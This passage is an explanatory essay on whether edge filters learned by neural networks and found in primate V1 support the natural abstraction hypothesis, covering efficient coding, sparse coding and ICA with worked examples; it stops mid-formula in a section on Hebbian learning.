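# Edge filters in neural networks as evidence for shared high-level concepts

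## What are edge filters and natural abstractions, and what is in dispute?

An edge filter is a small grid of numbers that responds strongly where the brightness of an image changes abruptly across a line, and weakly or not at all where the image is uniform. Artificial neural networks trained on photographs develop such filters in their first layers without anyone designing them. The primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the mammalian cortex to process visual input, contains cells that behave in much the same way.

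The natural abstraction hypothesis is the much broader claim that the world has compact high-level summaries, that human concepts such as "tree" are among them, and that many kinds of mind converge on them. John Wentworth proposed it. He is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some people count the shared edge filters as evidence for the hypothesis. Whether they should is hard to settle, because sharing an edge filter is very different from sharing a concept like "tree".

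### How a convolutional layer works

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats this until the filter has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map. Since the weights are the same at every position, a filter that detects a vertical edge at the top left will also detect one at the bottom right.

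Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a very small case. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, white (1) at both sides with a black (0) band down the middle, so that every row reads:

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

The filter has only two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. Over the first two pixels its response is (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0. One step to the right it covers a white pixel and a black one, and the response is (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 1. Inside the black band the response is 0 again, and where black gives way to white it is (1 × 0) + (−1 × 1) = −1. Each row of the feature map therefore reads:

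0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0

Only the two edges produce a response, and the sign of the response shows which side is lighter. The filter also has a preferred orientation. If the image is turned on its side, every response is 0, because the filter compares horizontal neighbors and the edges now run horizontally.

The textbook then shows how a layer can learn such weights. The layer starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error between its output and the feature map above. After ten adjustments, the weights in one run were 1.04 and −0.93. This exercise was bound to produce an edge filter because the target was itself an edge map. Edge filters also appear in the first layer of a network trained to recognize photographs, which needs explaining because the targets there are labels such as "dog".

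After the sum, the layer usually adds a constant, the bias, and then applies a nonlinear function, often the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. In the example, the rectifier would change the −1 to zero, so the filter would respond only to edges from white to black. The network would need a second filter, with weights −1 and 1, to detect edges from black to white. First layers contain many such mirror-image pairs.

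A color photograph consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Every filter in a layer produces its own feature map, and these maps become the channels of the next layer's input. A filter needs a separate grid of weights for each incoming channel, and the layer adds the results position by position into a single map (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). In their illustration, three filters each apply a separate 3 × 3 grid to each of two input maps, which takes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights.

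Real layers are far larger. In lecture slides by Quinton and Chin, a color image of 200 × 200 pixels becomes 48 feature maps and then 128. Each filter in the second layer covers 5 × 5 positions on all 48 maps, so it has 1,200 weights. It has to span all the maps because each one records where some simpler feature occurs. A feature is a property of the input that a unit of the network, or a direction in a layer's activity, responds to. A filter for corners, for instance, could combine a map of vertical edges with a map of horizontal ones.

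Such a filter combines neighboring positions through its spatial weights, as the pair 1 and −1 does, and combines different feature maps at one position through its channel weights. The first layer has only three color channels to combine, so a filter there is mostly a spatial pattern.

Each layer of filters increases the area of the image that a unit depends on. A unit in the first layer depends only on the pixels under its filter. If the first two layers both use 2 × 2 filters, each unit in the second layer depends on nine pixels, and the area keeps growing in later layers. Early layers, those nearest the input, can therefore respond only to small local patterns, while late layers, those nearest the output, can respond to whole objects.

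### Gabor functions and simple cells

The filters that networks learn are larger and smoother than a pair of numbers. Many look like a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out toward the margin. The usual mathematical description is the Gabor function, which multiplies a sinusoid (the stripes) by a Gaussian window (the fading). Mély and Serre (2016), in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, write the weight at column i and row j, counted from the center of the filter, as:

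w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / (2σ²)) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

Here u = i cos θ + j sin θ and v = −i sin θ + j cos θ are the coordinates i and j rotated by θ, the filter's orientation. The wavelength λ is the distance from one light stripe to the next, and its inverse is the spatial frequency. The width σ determines how quickly the stripes fade, and the aspect ratio γ determines how elongated the window is. The phase φ shifts the stripes relative to the window.

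The phase determines whether the filter responds most strongly to an edge or a line. For example, with θ = 0, γ = 1, σ = 1 and λ = 4, a phase of −90 degrees makes the middle row of weights 0, −0.61, 0, 0.61, 0. This is a softened edge filter, with a negative weight on one side and a positive weight on the other. A phase of zero makes the row −0.14, 0, 1, 0, −0.14, so the filter responds most strongly to a thin bright line.

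A narrower window locates a pattern more precisely but measures its frequency less precisely. According to *Filter Banks*, a chapter of an MIT computer vision textbook, the Gabor function achieves the best possible joint localization in position and frequency.

The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered the biological counterpart of edge filters by accident in 1958, while recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cells had not responded to round spots of light and dark. Then, hours into one recording, a cell fired rapidly as the two slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot.

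Hubel and Wiesel then divided the cells into simple and complex. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, lists their criteria for a simple cell: it has separate regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it, it sums its input roughly linearly, and the two kinds of region cancel out under diffuse light. The filter with weights 1 and −1 meets all three criteria before any bias or rectifier is applied. Complex cells do not meet all three, and they are much less sensitive to the exact position of a stimulus. Mély and Serre describe a standard model in which a complex cell squares and sums the outputs of several simple cells with the same orientation but different phases, which makes it something like a unit in a second layer.

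Physiologists can estimate a simple cell's weights by showing the animal visual noise and recording how the cell responds. Gabor functions usually describe these weights well. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024) fitted a convolutional model to simple and complex cells and found that Gabor functions matched most of the spatial patterns. They also found a continuum between the two classes, which textbooks separate sharply.

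The description has limits, though. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* (Lian et al., 2019) points out that cells with no preferred orientation occur in every layer of V1. Lindeberg instead favors derivatives of Gaussians, which also fit simple cells well. In networks, the first layers contain color-contrast filters as well as edge filters. Networks and V1 are therefore alike in general form, in that both have many filters that are localized, oriented and selective for a band of frequencies.

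The two cases are also not wholly independent. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* traces the design of these networks back to the physiology. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 arranged local detectors in layers, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and collaborators showed how to train such a system on handwritten ZIP codes. Engineers chose the small window that slides over the image, partly with the visual cortex in mind. The networks learned the striped pattern inside the window, so only that part of the resemblance can count as a discovery.

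Orientation-selective neurons also occur outside mammals. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's research program, quotes a survey by Jan Kirchner that finds them in fruit flies, pigeons and turtles as well as macaques. Only some species, however, arrange these cells in pinwheels across the cortex.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

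- Abstractability: for most physical systems, whatever matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human compatibility: those summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of cognitive system learn roughly the same summaries and use them.

The phrase "far away" matters most. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Knowing more about the atoms doesn't improve the prediction. In Wentworth's formulation, once you know a good summary, the internal details of distant systems are independent of one another.

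Noise and chaos erase detail. Wentworth's example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Even a slight uncertainty about their starting positions grows until nobody can predict where any one ball will be. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and the ideal gas law is built from these quantities. Wentworth argues elsewhere that something like this must be true quite often, or science could not work as it does. Billions of things might affect the speed of a sled on a hill, but controlling perhaps a dozen is enough to make the speed repeatable.

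The argument for convergence starts from the same point. In an example from *Natural Abstractions*, a mouse fleeing a cat gains nothing by tracking the cat's individual hairs, because noise swamps their effects before they reach the mouse. Information about the cat's position and direction does reach the mouse. An animal with quite different goals would receive the same information, so it would also benefit from tracking position and direction. On this argument, different minds need similar summaries because little other information is available for making predictions.

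Some of the three claims could be true and others false. For example, physical systems might have compact summaries that don't match human words, which would make the first claim true and the second false. *Natural Abstractions* also raises a difficulty about what counts as the same concept. One system might track a gear's speed and its temperature separately, while another tracks a weighted sum of the two. If every choice of weights worked equally well, there would be a continuous range of possible concepts and two minds would have no reason to pick the same one. The hypothesis therefore needs the useful abstractions to form a roughly discrete set. It is also unsettled which minds the claim covers. The review reports Wentworth's working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which is loose enough to include both brains and trained networks.

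Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and wrote in 2021 that the tools for testing it did not yet exist. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety work, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the topic.

### Edges, trees and human values

An edge is a poor example of the kind of summary Wentworth has in mind. A first-layer filter responds to only a handful of neighboring pixels, so the outline of a trunk, a shadow on the grass and a stripe of paint can all produce the same response. Edges are useful to many systems, which makes edge filters natural in a weak sense, but a single response carries little information about anything far from that patch of the image.

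Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses "tree" as an example. The concept leaves out the position of every cell and the pattern of the bark, but keeps information relevant to things elsewhere, including other trees. Some networks have a single neuron, or a single direction in a layer's activity, that responds to trees. A system could predict well without such a neuron or direction. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest would predict everything the trees do, but nothing in it would correspond to "tree" in any simple way. According to Wentworth, real systems use summaries because they lack the capacity to track that much detail.

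Extending the argument to human values requires an additional assumption. The essay treats values as a property of an abstract object, the human being, much as a branching pattern is a property of a tree. Wentworth expects the information in the concept "human" to separate into parts, with values as one of them. But a system could have a good concept of a human being without dividing it this way.

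Alignment proposals need high-level concepts because people's wishes are about trees, families and other people, and hardly ever about pixels or molecules. To give a system the goal of protecting people, its designers must find something inside it that represents people and make that the target. If the system has no such concept, or has one that differs from the human concept in unusual cases, the designers have no suitable target. *Convergence of abstractions*, an article from the research group Dovetail, describes a plan to find an accurate representation of human values in a system's model of the world, then build a simpler optimizer that aims at that representation. The article calls this far from sufficient for safety. Wentworth's "alignment by default", the hope that ordinary training might produce an aligned system, also needs such a representation. Shared edge filters do not provide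 one, so they matter to alignment for what they may indicate about the later layers.

Early filters are similar across neural networks and animals, and the dispute is over whether this makes it likely that the concepts formed later are similar too. The objection is that the theory of efficient coding already predicted the similarity in early filters, whether or not different minds share any concepts. According to this theory, sensory systems represent natural inputs with as little redundancy or resource use as their limits allow.

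## Why does efficient coding predict edge-like filters?

Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, first proposed efficient coding to explain what the early stages of a sensory system are for. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) considered three possible functions of nerve relays. They might detect a few key stimuli, such as the small moving objects that a frog snaps at. They might act as adjustable filters controlled by other parts of the nervous system. Or they might recode incoming messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Barlow gave most space to recoding, which he compared to an editor asking whether a story is news or something readers have heard before.

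A message with probability P carries −log P units of information, so a rare message carries more than a common one. A bundle of nerve fibers has a capacity C, the highest rate at which it could carry information. If it carries information at rate H, its redundancy is 1 − H/C, the share of the capacity that goes unused. Barlow assumed for simplicity that in each short interval a fiber either fires once or stays silent. The least redundant code is then the one that carries the same information with the fewest impulses on average.

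Barlow's illustration has two input fibers, A and B, and two output fibers. Suppose that in 1,000 intervals neither input fires 900 times, both fire 79 times, A fires alone 20 times and B fires alone once. Passing these patterns on unchanged takes 179 impulses. The four input patterns can be matched to the four output patterns in 24 ways without losing information. The codes that use the fewest impulses assign the most common input (silence) to the output with no impulses, and the rarest (B alone) to the output with two. The other two inputs each produce one impulse, and the total falls to 101.

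In any code of this kind, one of the output fibers fires exactly when A and B differ. This happens because A and B usually agree, not because anyone designed the code to detect differences. The filter with weights 1 and −1 also detects differences, between neighboring pixels.

The most efficient code would have been different if inputs had occurred with different frequencies. Barlow's principle therefore predicts edge-like filters only when combined with facts about the images that eyes receive.

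### What neighboring pixels have in common

Some of these facts come from *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987). David Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece, avoiding buildings and roads, and digitized them at 256 × 256 pixels. An image is a sum of sinusoidal gratings, each with its own spatial frequency, orientation, amplitude and phase. The power at a frequency f is the squared amplitude of the gratings at that frequency. In all six photographs the power fell roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cut the power to about a quarter. In random noise, where every pixel is independent, the power is the same at all frequencies.

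Field's explanation is that natural scenes look statistically alike from near and far. In two dimensions, the gratings of frequency f form a ring of circumference 2πf. If the power is k/f², the total energy between f and 2f is:

∫ (k/f²) × 2πf df = 2πk ln 2

The result doesn't depend on f, so each octave (each doubling of frequency) contains the same energy. Walking toward a scene shifts its structure to lower frequencies but leaves this balance unchanged. The rule holds only on average, and Field notes that the night sky and a field of grass would probably be exceptions.

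The power spectrum also determines how strongly pixels are correlated, since it is the Fourier transform of the correlation function. When most of the power lies at low frequencies, brightness usually changes slowly across the image, so neighboring pixels usually have similar values. With a 1/f² spectrum, the mean squared difference between two pixels grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. It increases as much from 4 pixels apart to 8 as it does from 8 to 16. A pixel is therefore a good predictor of its neighbor and also helps somewhat in predicting distant pixels. In Barlow's terms, a code that encodes every pixel separately is highly redundant.

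### Why correlations are not enough

One way to reduce this redundancy is to replace the pixels with uncorrelated outputs, as principal component analysis does. The analysis finds mutually perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images each one accounts for. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the pixels' covariance matrix.

For photographs, these patterns follow from a single assumption, that the statistics are the same at every position. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on the displacement d between them, so it is some function c(d). Multiplying a sinusoid of frequency k by the covariance matrix gives (in one dimension, for brevity):

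Σ c(x − x′) exp(ikx′) = [Σ c(d) exp(−ikd)] × exp(ikx)

The left sum runs over all positions x′, and the right sum runs over all displacements d. Multiplying a sinusoid by the matrix only scales it by a constant, so sinusoids are the eigenvectors, and the constant is the power at that frequency. Because power falls with frequency, the principal components run from coarse gratings to fine ones. Each component covers the whole image, whereas an edge filter covers only a small part of it.

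Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, computed the 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. Most resembled no known cortical cell. A few of the coarsest looked oriented, but noise with the same power spectrum and random phases produced components that looked identical. Such noise contains no edges, so the orientation in those few components cannot have come from edges.

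Correlations also do not determine a unique code. Whitening makes the outputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity matrix, I. Applying a rotation R to the outputs changes the covariance matrix to R I Rᵀ, which is still I, so every rotation of a whitened code is also uncorrelated. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) describes two extreme choices. Filters from principal components extend over the whole image patch and respond to a narrow band of frequencies. Another solution gives filters that have a center one pixel wide with a surround of opposite sign and respond to a very broad band. The filters of V1 cells lie somewhere between these extremes, and correlations provide no reason to prefer them.

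The missing information is in the phases. An edge is a sum of sinusoids of many frequencies that line up where the brightness jumps. The power spectrum records their amplitudes but not whether they line up. Bell and Sejnowski note that a photograph is still recognizable without its amplitude information but looks like noise without its phase information.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated the same limit on an image of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then synthesized a new image with those statistics, which had no oriented structure. When they used the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead, short pieces of line appeared. In an image made of lines, if two pixels have equal brightness, a third pixel farther along is likely to have the same brightness too. Pairwise correlations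 don't capture this regularity because it involves three pixels at a time.

### A worked example with two sources

A small example shows how statistics beyond correlations can pick out one rotation. Suppose that two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each follow a Laplacian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their values are usually close to zero and occasionally large, and excess kurtosis measures this tendency. For a variable y with mean zero, excess kurtosis is the average of y⁴ divided by the square of the average of y², minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable. For each of the two sources, the average fourth power is 6, so the excess kurtosis is 3.

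Now suppose that an observer has a whitened mixture of the two sources and doesn't know the rotation. The observer can examine the projection at any angle t:

y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t

Its variance is cos²t + sin²t, which is 1 at every angle. Two projections at right angles are always uncorrelated. Variances and correlations therefore reveal nothing about which angle is right. The average of y⁴, however, is 6 cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + 6 sin⁴t. Subtracting 3, written as 3(cos²t + sin²t)², cancels the middle term:

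excess kurtosis = 3(cos⁴t + sin⁴t)

| Angle t | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 |
| 15° | 1 | 2.625 |
| 30° | 1 | 1.875 |
| 45° | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 3 |

The kurtosis is highest at 0 and 90 degrees, where the projection is one pure source, and lowest at 45 degrees, where it is an equal mixture of both. An observer can therefore recover a source from the mixtures alone by turning the angle until the kurtosis is highest. The order and signs of the sources remain unknown.

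The contrast grows with the number of sources, because an equal mixture of n such sources has an excess kurtosis of 3/n, which is only 0.03 for 100 sources. This agrees with the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent variables approaches a Gaussian. If the sources were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be 0 at every angle and the search would fail. The uniqueness theorems for ICA make this condition precise.

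### Sparse coding

Field's 1987 study had already looked for codes in which a few units respond strongly and the rest hardly respond. The code that does this depends on the images: a list of pixels works for scattered dots, because nearly all the pixels are zero, while a list of sinusoids works for an image made of ten gratings, because only ten sinusoids are present. Field coded the six photographs with Gabor-like filters of various bandwidths and measured how much of the response came from the most active units. Bandwidths between about 0.5 and 1.5 octaves generally concentrated the response best, and simple cells have bandwidths in that region. But Field had chosen the Gabor shape in advance and called six images far too few for a proof.

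Bruno Olshausen and Field then let the shapes come from the data. Their model treats each image patch I(x, y) as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ(x, y), the basis functions, with coefficients aᵢ that change from patch to patch. Learning minimizes the cost:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error summed over all pixels, so minimizing it preserves information about the image. The second term penalizes active coefficients. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and all gave similar results.

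The penalty favors a few large coefficients over many small ones. For example, with σ = 1 and the penalty log(1 + x²), the coefficients (1, 1) have a total penalty of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The coefficients (√2, 0) have the same total squared activity but use only one pattern, and their total penalty is lower, at ln 3, or about 1.10.

Learning repeats three steps:

1. Keep the patterns fixed and adjust the coefficients for a patch until the cost nearly stops falling.
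2. Subtract the reconstruction from the patch. Change each pattern slightly in the direction of the remainder multiplied by that pattern's coefficient, averaged over many patches.
3. Rescale the patterns so that every coefficient keeps the same variance.

In the second step, each active pattern moves toward whatever the code failed to reproduce. The third step blocks a trivial solution. Without it, as *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (Loxley, 2013) points out, the value being minimized could fall simply because the coefficients shrank while the patterns grew to compensate.

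Olshausen and Field took ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, flattened their power spectrum, removed the highest frequencies, and extracted 16 × 16 pixel patches. The 192 basis functions started as random numbers and settled after about 400,000 presentations of patches. The great majority became localized, oriented and selective for a band of frequencies. On average, they had a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and 2 times for simple cells. The coefficients also became sparser, with their kurtosis rising from 7 for the random patterns to 20.

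A basis function is a pattern that the model adds to a reconstruction, not a filter that it applies to an image. To compare the model with physiology, Olshausen and Field probed each unit with single spots of light at every position, much as Hubel and Wiesel probed cells. The resulting receptive fields closely resembled the basis functions.

In their most useful control, they trained the same algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images made of a few random bright pixels, gratings from images made of a few gratings, and Gabor functions from images made of a few Gabor functions. The algorithm therefore recovers whatever elements the images are sparsely made of, and its cost function has no built-in preference for edges. In photographs, these elements turn out to be edges.

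Convolutional sparse coding, a later version of the method, is closer to a convolutional network because it slides each pattern across the whole image, as a convolutional layer slides a filter. When an image is instead cut into patches, the same edge appears in different positions, so many of the learned patterns are shifted copies of one another. Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding*, note that with the penalty |x| the problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima, as long as either the patterns or the coefficients stay fixed. Learning has to change both, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best combination. In practice, separate runs reach solutions of similar quality with slightly different patterns, so the theory predicts a type of filter rather than an exact set of weights.

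### Independent component analysis

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained edge filters by requiring the filters' outputs to be as independent as possible, a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Two outputs are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each patch x is a mixture x = As of independent sources s, with both the mixing matrix A and the sources unknown. It looks for a matrix of filters W that makes the outputs u = Wx as independent as possible. If it succeeds, the outputs are the sources, up to their order and scale.

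Bell and Sejnowski did not measure independence directly. They passed each output through an S-shaped function with a limited range, yᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ)), and adjusted W to maximize the joint entropy of the results. This entropy can be split into two parts:

H(y) = Σ H(yᵢ) − I(y)

H(yᵢ) is the entropy of a single output, and I(y) is the information that the outputs share. The joint entropy is greatest when each output is spread evenly over its whole range and the outputs share no information. Raising the joint entropy therefore tends to make the outputs independent, if the S-shaped function suits the distribution of the sources. The function Bell and Sejnowski used suits sources that are usually near zero and occasionally large.

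They trained the network on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Most of the 144 filters were localized and oriented. The filters' outputs had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for the filters with one-pixel centers. All three sets of outputs were uncorrelated, as were the projections at different angles in the worked example. Starting from random weights produced much the same filters but took longer.

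Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were very fine, whereas Olshausen and Field's patterns covered several scales. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen and Field's preprocessed images, they also obtained patterns at several scales, so part of the difference came from the preprocessing.

Sparse coding and ICA agree partly because they are closely related. ICA in this form assumes sparse sources, and Loxley shows that its learning rule follows from sparse coding when there is no noise and there are exactly as many patterns as pixels. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

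Restricted Boltzmann machines are less similar to ICA, but they learn similar filters. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network with a layer of on-off hidden units, and training adjusts its weights to make the training images more probable under the model. Wang, Melchior and Wiskott (2014), in *Gaussian-binary Restricted Boltzmann Machines on Modeling Natural Image Statistics*, tested such machines on separating two mixed sources and on natural images, and got results comparable to those of ICA. In *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics*, a machine with 196 hidden units trained on patches of 14 × 14 pixels also learned filters that resembled those of ICA.

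### Comparison with measured cells

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, compared whole distributions of filter properties with published measurements from macaque V1, a stricter test than whether the filters look like simple cells. They collected 4,212 calibrated photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns. A typical run of ICA used 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels, and their algorithm searched directly for filters with extreme kurtosis, as in the worked example.

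Four properties matched: spatial-frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, filter length and the ratio of length to width. Statistical tests found no significant difference for any of the four, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.68. But the tests were fairly lenient and would have missed modest differences, because the error bars included the large variation between sets of photographs. For length, van Hateren and van der Schaaf could compare only the shapes of the distributions, because the camera and the eye sample the world at different resolutions.

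The filters' preferred spatial frequencies did not match those of simple cells at all. Simple cells range from coarse to fine, while nearly all the ICA filters were about as fine as the pixel grid allowed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf suspected that the model needed moving images, and a preliminary analysis of video produced many filters for low frequencies. Loxley obtained a range of scales from still images by fitting the parameters of Gabor functions directly, with sparse coding as the objective. Learning mainly affected the functions' size, elongation and frequency, and did not improve their orientation or phase.

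The filters also varied with the scenery. Photographs of a waterside with grass and reeds and photographs taken inside a wood both produced edge-like filters, but with different distributions of orientation bandwidth. Frames from television programs, including sports and feature films, gave results similar to those from the main collection. Efficient coding therefore robustly predicts edge filters for ordinary visual surroundings, though the distribution of their properties depends on what the system sees.

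### Why edges play the part of sources

ICA was first useful for problems such as separating voices in a mixed recording, where the sources are easy to identify. The sources of a photograph are less obvious. The image forms when light reflects from three-dimensional objects onto a flat surface, and nearer objects hide farther ones. Loxley describes efficient coding as a possible step toward reversing this process and recovering independent causes from the pixels.

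When the boundary between a dark branch and the sky crosses a patch, the pixels on one side are dark and those on the other are light, so a single cause has changed many pixels together. Barlow called such events "suspicious coincidences". A code with a pattern for that boundary can describe the change with one coefficient, whereas a code made of pixels or gratings needs many. Most small patches contain few boundaries or none, so the coefficient is usually near zero and sometimes large. Knowing whether a boundary crosses one part of the patch also helps fairly little in predicting whether an unrelated one crosses another part. Edges therefore roughly meet the worked example's two requirements for its sources, that they be independent and far from Gaussian.

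A grating-like filter that covers the whole patch responds a little to every boundary in it, so its output is a mixture of many sources. Mixing brings kurtosis closer to zero, which also explains the lower kurtosis that Bell and Sejnowski measured for principal components.

Efficient coding also helps to explain why the filters are short. Real contours bend, so a long straight filter would match few of them. Olshausen and Field say that sinusoids of different frequencies align in phase only locally along a curved contour, and that filters with a bandwidth of one to two octaves capture this alignment best.

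Edges do not fully fit the model, which treats an image as a sum of independent patterns. Objects in an image hide one another instead of adding together, and a long contour passes through several filters in a row, which makes their outputs depend on one another. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf say only that the outputs are as independent as a linear transformation can make them.

None of this reasoning depends on what the boundary belongs to. Field made a similar point in 1987 when he hesitated to call cortical cells feature detectors. His analysis measured information by how much images vary, and gave no preference to any object or event that might matter to an animal.

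### What the theory predicted, and when

Efficient coding explained V1's oriented cells decades after Hubel and Wiesel had found them. Olshausen and Field were looking for a principle that would reproduce these cells, and other researchers had already tried different learning rules with the same aim without obtaining a full set of such filters. Some of the theory's success with V1 may therefore come from researchers trying different objectives until one worked.

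For deep networks, the prediction came before the observation. Olshausen and Field published in 1996, and Bell and Sejnowski presented an early version of their result, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, at about the same time. AlexNet, which brought deep learning into wide use by winning the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest, came about sixteen years later. Its first layer contained the kind of oriented, striped filters that efficient coding had predicted, along with patches of color.

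The calculations of the 1990s used unlabeled photographs and a single layer of patterns or filters, with no later layers where a concept such as "tree" could form. These results alone give reason to expect edge filters in any system that codes photographs efficiently, whatever concepts it later learns. However, AlexNet was trained to assign labels and had no explicit penalty on active units, so critics can question whether efficiency explains its edge filters.

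## Do edge filters depend on efficient coding, or on learning real categories?

Experiments suggest that networks can learn edge filters without being trained to encode images efficiently or to recognize real categories. Edge filters emerge under many training objectives, some of which have nothing to do with efficiency. AlexNet learned its edge filters while learning to name objects in photographs, but networks develop much the same spatial patterns when every label in the training set is random.

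### How much efficiency do edge filters add?

ICA favors edge filters because their outputs are closer to independent than those of other filters. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) measured this advantage using multi-information, the amount of information that a code's outputs share.

Rotating a whitened code leaves its outputs uncorrelated, so the baseline was a random rotation, which gave filters with no regular structure. Any further improvement from ICA's rotation must come from the shape of the filters. For color patches of 7 × 7 pixels, random decorrelation lowered the multi-information by 4.07 bits per output, and ICA lowered it by another 0.13. ICA's edge filters contributed 3.2% of the total reduction. They contributed 2.4% for gray patches, and the share stayed near 3% for larger patches.

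Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a model that ignores filter shape. It assumes that the probability of a whitened patch depends only on the length of its vector of outputs, which is roughly the patch's contrast. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so under this model edge filters are no better than random ones. The model has two adjustable parameters, compared with more than 10,000 for ICA, yet it fitted the photographs better. Relative to random decorrelation, it saved 0.28 bits per output on color patches and 0.29 on gray ones, while ICA saved 0.16 and 0.09.

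ICA fits poorly because its outputs are not independent. Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each output separately across patches to remove any dependence between outputs. They then converted the result back to the random code. The values became almost Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts for mixtures of many independent sources, whereas the same code gives sharply peaked values for real photographs.

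Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage were larger. Lewicki and Olshausen reported 15 to 20%, but preprocessing had already removed much of the correlation from their images. Lee and colleagues reported more than 100% for color images, but Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the same photographs. Researchers also disagree about how much structure there is to capture. One group estimated that dependencies beyond correlations account for a fifth as much redundancy as correlations do, and another estimated that they account for more.

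Eichhorn and colleagues accept that such dependencies matter for vision and argue only that linear edge filters capture few of them. In their preliminary work, dividing each response by the overall activity improved the code almost as much for filters without orientation selectivity as for filters with it.

Edge filters are still predicted to appear even though the gain is small. ICA finds them reliably because optimization favors even a slight improvement. But a saving of about 3% is a weak reason for V1 to have evolved around such filters, so other explanations of V1 are worth considering.

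### Where the predicted filters differ from real cells

The match with physiology is also imperfect. In several species, a significant proportion of simple cells have globular receptive fields, with a round center and a surround of opposite sign. According to *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (2013), standard sparse coding and ICA produce few or no such filters. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites Ringach, who found important differences between ICA's components and the receptive fields of macaque simple cells.

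Researchers have replied by making the models more realistic. The study of occlusions compared a model in which image elements can hide one another, as objects do, with two forms of sparse coding in which the elements add up. All three produced many Gabor-like filters, but their shares of globular filters differed markedly. A network of simulated spiking neurons in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) learned both blob-like and Gabor-like receptive fields. Gabor functions fitted the receptive fields of 369 of its 400 excitatory neurons with an error below 10%.

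Sparse coding accounts for highly selective cells better than simpler models do. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) compared three networks trained on a million image patches. All three learned oriented filters, but the sparse coding units, which inhibit one another, responded to a narrower range of orientations than units in the other two networks. Some cells in monkeys also seem more selective than units in a single layer could be without such competition.

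These replies make it plausible that some form of efficient coding can reproduce the details of V1. They are weaker as tests of the theory, because the modelers already knew which cells they had to reproduce.

### Other learning rules that produce edges

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explain why so many models arrive at the same filters. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the input and the receiving neuron are active together. In their general form, the weights w change after each input x according to:

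Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx)

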